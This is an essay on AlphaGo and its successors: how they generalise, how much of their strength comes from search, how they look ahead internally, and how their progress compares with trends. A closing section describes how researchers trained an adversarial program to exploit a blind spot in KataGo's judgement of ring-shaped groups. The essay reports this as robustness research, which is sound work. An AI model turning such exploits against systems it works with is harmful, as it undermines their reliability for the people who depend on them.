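*The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor, 2016) explains that the difficulty in machine learning lies less in finding a rule that classifies the examples at hand than in finding one that works on future examples. AlphaGo's value network at first memorised the complete human games it was trained on, and its error was about twice as large on new games as on those games. It generalised once the team trained it on single positions from separate games of self-play.

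The design of the network was not the main problem, because the policy network learned from the same human games without memorising them to anything like this extent. The match version predicted 58.0% of moves in training and 55.4% in testing. The difference lies in the labels. Every position in a game has its own next move, so 29.4 million positions gave the policy network 29.4 million labels. The value network had to predict the result, which is the same for the whole game:

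$$\frac{29.4 \text{ million positions}}{160{,}000 \text{ games}} \approx 184 \text{ positions per result}$$

The value network could reach a low training error by recognising which of 160,000 games a position came from, and a network with millions of weights has enough capacity to memorise that many. An image classifier trained on thousands of frames from each of a few hundred home videos would have the same problem. It might learn to label any frame that shows a certain sofa as "cat". Taking only one position from each game removed the shortcut, because recognising a game no longer helped the network with any other position.

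The team noticed the problem only because its test positions came from games not used in training. If it had tested the network on unused positions from the training games, the network could have relied on the results it had memorised and would have appeared highly accurate.

AlphaGo Zero's developers later found another way to prevent memorising, which worked even on human games that each still had a single result. They trained a network of the new design to predict moves and results together, and gave errors in the result only a hundredth of the weight of errors in the move. Learning to predict moves probably forced the network to represent what was happening on the board, and it could then use that representation to estimate who was winning.

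So the same kind of network can memorise or generalise, depending on its data and training targets. Taylor considered a computer to have learned a concept when it abstracted something from experience and could apply it to a problem. By that standard, the second value network had some concept of a winning position, since its error was almost the same on new positions as on those it was trained on. But the new positions came from the same kind of self-play as the training data, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the network would evaluate unusual ones.

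Clark and Storkey had the same concern about their move predictors, which had learned only from positions in games between strong players. In a real game, both the opponent and the network would make moves that no expert would. The networks still beat GnuGo consistently, so what they had learned carried over at least to games against that program.

### How far the comparison holds

Scientific American described AlphaGo's convolutional networks as the same technology that labels photographs. This is accurate for the first stage of the policy network's training, which DeepMind called "classification". The description fits the input less well, because people chose which features of the board to calculate and a search solved the ladders before the network received the position. It is also incomplete for the value network, which produces a single number and learned from games that another network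 played, not from human labels.

Researchers have since changed the networks in both fields. Many vision systems now use transformers, in which every part of the input can draw directly on every other part, so distant information does not have to pass through many layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that recent vision systems often combine convolution for local detail with transformers for information from across the image.

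Go programs still commonly use convolution. KataGo, which *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* still counted as state of the art in December 2025, is built on it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that KataGo's developer also added layers that summarise the whole board, because convolution alone has a limited reach.

Ju and colleagues tested whether transformers could replace convolution. They trained six-block networks on a 9 × 9 board and matched each against the same set of KataGo networks. The convolution-only network won 54.6% of its games and the transformer-only network 39.9%. The transformer network was also slower and had fewer than half as many weights, so its lower win rate may not come only from failing to detect local patterns. A network that alternated two convolutional blocks with one transformer block did best, at 60.8%. In vision, by contrast,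 earlier work had found that grouping the transformer blocks after the convolutional ones worked better.

On the full board, the researchers trained two ten-block networks on a million human games and tested how well they recognised ladders. The convolutional network was right 59% of the time, while the second network, which had transformer blocks in place of three convolutional ones, was right 80% of the time.

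## How much of the strength came from recognition and how much from search

An image classifier passes a photograph through its layers once and gives its answer. AlphaGo's networks also processed each position in one pass, but the program applied them to thousands of positions that might arise later in the game and compared the results. "Pattern recognition" is a fair description of the whole program if the networks were already strong without this search, but if they were weak without it, AlphaGo's success depended on examining the consequences of moves.

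### Taking AlphaGo apart

Silver and colleagues tested the self-play policy network without any search, and it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network, trained only on human games, had won 11% of its games against Pachi. But Pachi was much weaker than the best programs. The policy network that imitated humans, which AlphaGo used in its search, won 55% of its games against Pachi at a higher setting and only 8% against Crazy Stone.

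The team also removed different combinations of AlphaGo's components and held a tournament between the resulting programs, each running on one machine with five seconds per move. Versions that searched without the policy network took their starting probabilities from a much simpler formula based on small local patterns.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Tree search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
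| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest program from another developer, was rated 1,929. The full AlphaGo won 95% of its games against the version without the value network, 99% against the one without rollouts and 100% against the one without the policy network.

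The version without rollouts still beat every other developer's program, winning 74% of its games against Crazy Stone and 84% against Zen. It still searched a tree of possible moves, so Brundage's description of AlphaGo outperforming all existing systems "even without MCTS" overstates the result. Without tree search, the policy network was rated more than 400 points below Crazy Stone.

AlphaGo's strength is hard to divide between its networks and its search because it depended on combining them. Removing the search, along with the value network and rollouts that served it, lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 1,373 points. Keeping the search but removing both deep networks lowered it by 1,433. Either reduced version was only a little stronger than Pachi. The version without deep networks still used small patterns learned from human games to choose which moves to explore and to play its rollouts,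 so it was not a test of search without any recognition.

AlphaGo also played better when it searched more with the same networks. At two seconds per move, its rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread (one simulation running at a time) to 2,564 with four and 2,778 with sixteen. The second fourfold increase in threads added 214 points, compared with 361 for the first.

A network that plays better alone is not always more useful in a search. AlphaGo took its candidate moves from the human-imitating network because it worked better in search than the stronger self-play network. For evaluating positions, a value network based on the self-play policy worked better than one based on the human-imitating policy. A policy network with 256 filters per layer beat the 192-filter version used in matches in 67% of their games without search but only 55% with search, probably because the larger network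 took about one and a half times as long to process each position.

The value network shows how recognition can replace some of the search. One way to evaluate a position is to have a strong self-play policy finish the game from there 100 times and average the results. Silver and colleagues found that a single pass through the value network was nearly as accurate and needed 15,000 times less computation. The program had already played many games against itself during training, and the network learned from their results to estimate the outcome of a position without playing the game to the end.

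### Move 37

Move 37 in the second game against Lee is the best-known example of AlphaGo departing from human play. According to DeepMind, the policy network gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Because that network had learned to predict human moves, the figure is an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, and only weak evidence of whether the move was good.

The published search formula shows roughly how AlphaGo could still find a move that its policy network gave a 1-in-10,000 probability. If the average result of every move stayed at zero, the search would divide its visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities, so it would first try this move after about 10,000 simulations. One processor thread could run about 1,000 simulations a second on an empty board, so ten threads would need about a second, and AlphaGo had far more than ten. If the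 first visits gave good results, the search would visit the move more often.

Search could therefore select move 37 even though the policy network gave it a low probability. But search also relied on learning, because in the published design the value network supplied half of every evaluation. Move 37 is good evidence that AlphaGo did more than reproduce human patterns, but weaker evidence against the view that it recognised patterns, because the value network had learned its own patterns from self-play.

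### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

DeepMind also rated AlphaGo Zero with and without search, using a larger version than the one that trained for three days. This version trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. With five seconds of search per move, Silver and colleagues gave it a rating of 5,185. The same network, always playing its most probable move without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, the share of games that the bare network should win against the full program is

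$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(5185-3055)/400}} \approx \frac{1}{211{,}000}$$

Nobody has played enough games to check this estimate. It is extrapolated from games against opponents of different strengths, and we can conclude from it only that the bare network would almost never win.

The bare network was still very strong by the standards of 2015. Using one pass per move, it was rated only 89 points below the original AlphaGo, which had beaten Fan Hui in London two years earlier with a full search and 176 graphics processors. By the same formula, it would be expected to win about 37% of games against that version.

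AlphaGo Zero's network had learned to copy the moves that its own search selected during training. Its rating without search therefore measures how much it had learned from that search, not what a network could learn without any program's search.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without searching during the game. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion moves, which would take a single copy more than 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates.

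The largest network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the network runs about 30 times per turn. It never examines the opponent's replies.

This network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move (95.6%). Memorisation can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the positions were in the network's training data.

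Against other programs on Lichess, however, the network's rating was only 2,299. Programs exploit a single tactical mistake much more reliably than people do, which probably explains some of the difference. In a tournament between programs, the network rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data, so it should score about 9% of the points in games between the two. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a network can learn to approximate Stockfish's search remarkably well, but not perfectly.

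AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, were also measured with and without search. The table compares each program's policy network alone with the full program. The two chess programs are rated on the same scale, but the other rows each use a different one.

| Program | Policy network alone | With search | Expected share of points for the network alone |
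|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine | 1,517 | 2,890 | 1 in 2,700 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | 5,185 | 1 in 211,000 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 1 in 55 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 1 in 27 |

Search made a large difference in every case. It seems to matter less in chess, but the chess programs ran only 400 simulations per move, and draws give the weaker side points it could not get in Go.

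In some chess positions, recognition may have an advantage over search. One example is a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through. A program that only searches can examine many moves without finding a breakthrough and still be unable to rule one out further ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds the only move to save such a position and correctly evaluates it as a draw.

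### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that plays well without search may have learned a huge number of patterns, or it may have learned to work out future moves inside its own layers. Earlier studies of AlphaZero did not settle this. In 2022 McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network using probes, which are small models trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal values. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts that human players did not have, and taught some of them to grandmasters. These studies show that people can understand some of the network's knowledge, and that its knowledge can go beyond theirs. But neither team tested for look-ahead, and a concept such as king safety can describe the current position without reference to future moves.

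Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of internal values for each of the 64 squares. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. To choose the knight move because it leads to checkmate, the network would need some internal record of the rook move, which comes two moves later, counting each player's move separately.

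The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the solution no longer worked as well. They then copied the internal values for one square from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. If the output changes a lot, the network was using information stored on that square. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the later move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. For a move with a probability of 50%, this means

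$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%$$

Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important of the other 61 squares had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero reduced a probability of 50% to 18% or less. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

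Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they had followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz found some evidence that it does in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). In 609 puzzles with two good continuations, disrupting the squares involved in one often led the network to choose the other. He also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, although the probe had low accuracy at that distance.

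Cruz's results also give sceptics some support. The component that carries information backwards matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, as in the knight example. It matters less in other kinds of sequence, and for some kinds no single component of this type stands out. A general search procedure would treat all these cases alike. The network may instead have learned many specialised shortcuts, each accounting for future moves in one common type of position.

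Even on that reading, a network can work through consequences in a single pass. The contrast between a classifier that recognises and a program that reasons is therefore too simple, at least for networks trained on games. A more reliable difference is the amount of computation available. Leela's network applies the same 15 layers to every position, however hard, whereas a tree search can continue for as long as there is time. None of these experiments examined AlphaGo's own networks, which were convolutional and much older, so we don't know whether those networks looked ahead in this way.

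Search and recognition also differ when a position is unlike anything in the training data. A search can apply the rules to any board and needs only some way to evaluate the positions it reaches. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted to another piece, such as those with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles.

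They then tried much stranger boards, with up to 15 white knights. The network still made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but its move was among Stockfish's top ten in only 13.8% of positions. In Chess960, it also played worse than programs that search. Its ability to make legal moves carried over to strange positions much better than its ability to choose good ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models, which play decently in positions that resemble their likely training data and much less reliably elsewhere.

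A network can also look ahead internally without the look-ahead determining its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. They repeated Jenner's tests on the puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still operating. A probe could predict the later move up to 79% of the time.

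About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they adjusted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The adjustment also made it fail some puzzles it had solved, though on a general set it solved four new puzzles for every one it newly failed.

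In these puzzles, a habit learned from ordinary positions overrode a correct calculation. A tree search can correct the error because it plays out the sacrifice and evaluates what follows. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the same puzzles, its most-visited move was the solution in 99.4% of them.

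## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go

People who say that AlphaGo broke the trend may mean that Go programs suddenly became much stronger, that DeepMind had found a new kind of method, or that AI as a whole had suddenly advanced. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a team could make a large jump in a single game by using familiar techniques with far more computers, and that jump might only bring progress in the game level with progress in the rest of AI.

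### How to measure a break

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has looked for sudden advances in the history of many technologies. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers work out a past rate of progress and compare each new data point with what that rate predicted. One can express the difference in years. If a program is $\Delta$ points stronger than the previous best, which appeared $t$ years earlier, and programs usually gain $r$ points a year, the size of the break is

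$$D = \frac{\Delta}{r} - t$$

If programs usually gain 200 Elo points a year, one that gains 1,000 in a year has made five years' progress, so $D$ is four years. In chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports a four-year break in 2008 and no break longer than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which she dates to 2017. She warns that the early data is poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later argued with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo, put the usual rate of improvement at about 200 Elo points a year, a little less than one amateur dan, which DeepMind treated as roughly 230 points.

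The rate was not steady, though. According to *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing-list post, the program Zen rose from 1 dan on the KGS server in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, and nothing in principle prevented further gains. But in the tournament table that Silver and colleagues published in 2016, Zen and Crazy Stone were still only 6 dan. Zen had gained four ranks in the first three years, about 300 Elo points a year, but only about one rank in the next three, fewer than 80 points a year. The single-machine AlphaGo was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone, a lead that would take about three years to gain at the faster rate and more than twelve at the slower one.

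Games against professionals give a rough check. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that a program beat a 5-dan professional with a seven-stone handicap in 2010, and that Zen beat the 9-dan Takemiya Masaki with five stones in 2012. Early in 2014, Crazy Stone beat another top professional, Norimoto Yoda, with four. The handicap had fallen by three stones in four years. At that rate, programs would have reached even games in about 2019, three years after the match in Seoul. The estimate can't be more exact because it relies on single games by different programs against different opponents.

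### Who thought it was a decade away

DeepMind's paper cited two articles from 2000 and 2002 and a Wired article from 2014 for the claim that a win over a professional was at least ten years off. The first two predate MCTS, so of the three, only the Wired article reflects expectations shortly before AlphaGo.

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Alex Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching MCTS, traced the forecast to Rémi Coulom, the developer of Crazy Stone. After Crazy Stone beat Yoda, Coulom had said that machines would need another ten years to beat the best players without a head start. Irpan thought it unfair to cite the remark without mentioning that Coulom made it before the Go networks of December 2014 appeared. The forecast was about the best players, and Fan Hui was not one of them. It pointed to 2024, so AlphaGo's win over Lee came about eight years early.

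Other people had expected a shorter wait. Brundage collected several examples:

- In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early.
- In 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most.
- At about the same time, according to Alex Champandard, a gathering of game-AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

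Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion, and he suspected that people who repeated the ten-year figure had picked the most pessimistic expert. His own examples are also a selection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the trend too, writing in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. So two people extrapolating from much the same record arrived at different dates, 2015 and about 2024.

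Yamashita was also a little lucky. He made his forecast while Zen was improving quickly, and Brundage concedes that anyone who redid the calculation in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. The forecast was nearly right because neural networks then sped up progress again.

Other Go programs had begun to improve quickly before DeepMind's announcement. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Facebook's darkforest, the work of one or two people, gained two or three ranks in a few months and held a solid 5 dan. DeepMind's comparison with other programs left out this progress. Crediting Zen with one more rank would cut AlphaGo's lead by roughly 230 rating points, leaving more than 700. These programs show that DeepMind was not alone in using neural networks, but they are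 not evidence that the older programs would have reached AlphaGo's level without them.

### How much of the jump was hardware

AlphaGo's networks ran on graphics processors (GPUs), while ordinary processors (CPUs) ran the search and the rollouts. Brundage noticed that the same program's rating rose from around 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000 when it ran on more processors, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. The largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and the one that beat Fan was somewhat smaller. The Crazy Stone in the table is the 2015 version, so $t$ is close to zero and the last column is AlphaGo's lead divided by 200.

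| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo with one GPU | 48 | 1 | about 2,200 | about 270 | 1.4 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo against Fan | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 6.1 |

Brundage described the smallest version of AlphaGo as only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. A lead of 270 Elo points still means winning about 83% of games, and this version had two seconds per move while Crazy Stone had five. But the lead is only about one amateur rank, which people would not have called a breakthrough.

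How much of the jump came from hardware depends on the baseline. The extra processors added 250 of the 1,211 points, or about a fifth, when measured from the single machine, and about 940, or more than three quarters, when measured from the version with one GPU. Brundage suggested at the time running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. That comparison would settle the question, but nobody has published it, so I don't think either figure can be called the right one.

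The older programs might not have gained much from such a cluster. DeepMind ran each rival on the best hardware it supported, and Crazy Stone could not use a GPU. Making a program play better by using hundreds of GPUs is itself an advance in software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a study of chess, Go and three other fields, attributes half or more of all improvement to computing power, but that share includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the power.

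Extra hardware also brought diminishing gains. Going from one GPU to eight added nearly 700 Elo points, though part of that came from longer thinking time, and going from eight to 176 added only 250. The day before the Seoul match, Brundage extrapolated the relationship between GPUs and Elo to about five minutes per move. He estimated that hardware and time alone might bring AlphaGo to around 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He assumed constant returns and warned that they might not hold. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had also improved the program, so the result doesn't test his projection.

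Brundage also wanted to adjust for effort and for the human games AlphaGo trained on. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, and he compared the project's scale to Deep Blue's. After all these adjustments, he thought that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that it was not obvious whether it had departed from a properly adjusted trend.

Nobody had measured how Go strength depends on the size of a team, so adjusting for a large company's greater effort can explain a jump of any size. The adjustment also doesn't help forecasters much, because they would have had to predict in 2014 that Google would fund the attempt.

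### Whether the method was new

Irpan found AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising". The developers of the December 2014 network had already briefly tried combining it with MCTS. He wrote that, from then on, computer Go seemed to need only a way to make that combination fast enough.

The ratings of AlphaGo's reduced versions show how strong a program built with this approach would have been. The version without a value network, which is close to what Irpan had in mind, was rated 487 points above Crazy Stone, about half the full single-machine program's lead. Most of the remaining lead came from the value network, which was not part of the approach Irpan described.

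Irpan also wrote after the announcement, when it was easier to see how such a result could be reached, but one part of the paper surprised him. He had assumed that all the improvement came from search. Instead, self-play had made the policy network much stronger even without search, though the network that self-play started from predicted human moves hardly better than the 2014 network. He thought this improvement mattered more than how DeepMind had combined the networks with search.

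AlphaGo was therefore new mainly as a combination of known parts. Other teams caught up quickly after DeepMind published its paper. According to computer-go.info's *Past computer-computer results*, the programs Zen and CGI each beat a 9-dan professional 2–0 without a handicap in July 2017, less than two years after AlphaGo's games against Fan. We can't tell how long these teams would have needed without DeepMind's paper.

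### What a jump in Go implies for AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about AlphaGo in online discussions in September 2021. They mainly discussed whether AI will become transformative suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects, or through steady improvement that people can watch and extrapolate.

Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo contained little innovation relative to earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He said people could always find precursors in the technology, but these would not be "smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". This is a good reply to anyone who treats Irpan's visible route as proof of steady progress, because a small addition to known parts can produce a large change in results.

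Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the break. By his count, programs had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan was 4 or 5 ranks stronger about four years later, with one of those ranks due to hardware. That is about one rank a year, which is close to the trend. Starting from 2012 makes the break look smaller than in the table above, because it spreads the gain over years in which Go programs hardly improved.

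Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen ranks with hindsight to make the jump look predictable, and said Elo was the obvious measure. Christiano answered that by a rank he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. But when he redid the sum in Elo for AlphaGo Zero, he got a much larger break. It was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, so

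$$D = \frac{3{,}200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years}$$

He subtracted at least two years for hardware and allowed for the fact that self-play ratings exaggerate differences between very strong programs. His final estimate was still "probably 10 years ahead". Because he was arguing for steady progress, this is strong evidence that Go programs did jump ahead of the trend. AlphaGo was a few years ahead when it beat Fan and Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was perhaps ten years ahead.

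Christiano's main argument did not depend on the size of the break. He said DeepMind could improve so much on earlier programs because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". When many well-funded teams are already working on a problem, they find most of the easy improvements early, and no newcomer can leap far ahead. He expected companies to spend enormous sums on AI before it could transform the world, so he expected AI to progress more steadily than Go had. He accepted that "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast", but did not think it would be like AlphaZero.

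The record in chess fits his view, since chess attracted much more work than Go and had no break in the trend as long as ten years. But this is only one comparison, and AlphaZero appeared just before that record ends. Yudkowsky doubted that manufacturing industries, where many small improvements add up to a smooth curve, were the right comparison for AI. He preferred the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, which did something that slightly worse versions could not do at all. One reader of the exchange added that heavy investment might not prevent a jump, because companies could spend billions on the kinds of AI that sell and neglect the kind that would produce a sudden advance.

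AlphaGo is not evidence for one account over the other, because a jump in a neglected game is consistent with both. The jump also doesn't show that AI in general had jumped. Much of it looks like Go catching up with progress that researchers had already made in image recognition and Atari games.

Brundage drew a narrower lesson, that programs can pass through the human range quickly. He found that in Atari games they were near human level only around 2014 and 2015, before their average score rose to about six times the human one. Go took longer, more than thirty years by Grace's figure, but programs spent most of that time getting from beginner to strong amateur. The top human ranks lie close together, and AlphaGo passed through them in less than two years. Brundage added that how sudden this looks depends on when someone builds the program. The same algorithms would probably not have reached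 superhuman strength on the computers available ten or twenty years earlier, and might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step if they had been built ten or twenty years later.

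## How Go programs and image classifiers fail

AlphaGo's rating measures how well it played in ordinary games. A program could earn a high rating by learning what decides a game of Go, or by learning many patterns that hold in the positions that usually come up. Unlike ordinary games, unusual positions can show which of these it learned. Someone who knows that a group is captured when it has no liberties left can apply this rule to a group of any shape, but a learned pattern may fail on an unfamiliar one. The errors a system makes under distribution shift (a difference between the cases it trained on and those it encounters in use) are therefore evidence about what it learned.

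### Lee's move 78

AlphaGo had won the first three games when Lee, playing White in the fourth, wedged a stone among Black's in the centre of the board at move 78. DeepMind later gave this move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's own move 37, so the search had probably not examined it much in advance.

This explains why the move was unexpected, but not why AlphaGo answered it badly. Once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo could search its replies as thoroughly as on any other turn. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the mistake came at move 79. At that point, the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate did not drop sharply until around move 87.

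During the third game, Yudkowsky had posted an essay comparing people who thought they could spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see exploitable patterns in share prices by eye. He later added that the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this. He described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs", meaning that its odd-looking moves were mostly too clever for people to understand, but a few were simply bad. He used the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage when a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn to exploit its flaws. He thought chess programs had left that stage years before, but that the window might be wider than he had believed. He didn't know whether AlphaGo's flaw was superficial or fundamental, and one lost game was not enough evidence to tell.

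### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

To investigate further, researchers needed a strong program they could play against as often as they liked. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is open source, and many professionals use it to practise and analyse their games. Like AlphaZero, it learns through self-play, with additions that speed up training, such as predicting who will own each point at the end of the game. With 4,096 simulations per move, the 2022 version was much stronger than the best human players.

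Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describes an AlphaZero-style procedure with a few changes:

- The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, not against itself.
- It learned only from its own moves, because it had to learn how to beat KataGo, not how to play like it.
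- When its search reached a turn that belonged to KataGo, it used KataGo's policy network to predict the reply. An ordinary self-play program assumes that its opponent would choose moves as it does.
- It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they could not inspect its weights. In a game, the adversary could only make legal moves.

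The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it beat KataGo's network, which was playing without search, in 99.9% of games. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules in the experiment, a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory cancelled the points there unless KataGo captured them first. KataGo passed without capturing them, when its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%. This is a weak example of a failure at Go, because human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and award KataGo the game. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

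They repeated the training against the protected version and got an adversary that won by capturing stones. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table gives its results against the unprotected KataGo, with the adversary limited to 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
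| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from few games, and the difference between them could be due to chance. But KataGo still lost most of its games with 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

A 97.3% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, but the adversary was a very poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. It also lost to one of the researchers, a novice. A single rating per player can't describe results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

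### The ring that KataGo misjudged

In a typical game, the adversary begins by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere and estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate drops only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its stones any time before move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. A player can usually save such a ring by capturing the small group inside it.

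Wu suggested that the failure comes from how a network counts liberties. To judge a group, the network has to combine information from all the group's stones, and it may do this by passing liberty counts from each stone to the next. This process stops at the ends of a chain, but in a ring it can continue and count the same liberties repeatedly, so that three look like six, then nine, and the group seems safe.

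Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They took positions containing a ring and broke the ring by changing as little as one stone, without affecting any group's liberties or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards completely differently. The ring shape itself therefore triggers the error, although this doesn't prove that the network counts liberties the way Wu described.

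Other programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then used its plan himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other people later beat several more programs in the same way.

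### Why search did not fix the error

Silver and colleagues had suggested that tree search works well with neural networks because the network's occasional large errors cancel out when the search averages its evaluations. In these games the errors probably didn't cancel, because most of the positions KataGo examined still contained the ring, and the network scored all of them too high. The search could correct this error only by following a line of play as far as the capture.

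More search helped KataGo up to a point. Wang and colleagues collected ten positions in which it had missed its last chance to win. It chose a wrong move in all ten with 1,600 simulations, but a winning move in eight with 500,000. These positions came from games against an early version of the adversary, and the finished version set longer traps. The capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used 10 million simulations. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

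Earlier in its training, the adversary had used a different attack on large groups, only some of which were rings. Against that attack, a weaker version of KataGo sometimes survived where a stronger one lost. The weaker version made more defensive moves when it was ahead, many of them unnecessary, and some happened to save the large group, as sometimes happens with human beginners. It did not seem to recognise the danger any better than the stronger version.

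### Three attempts at a defence

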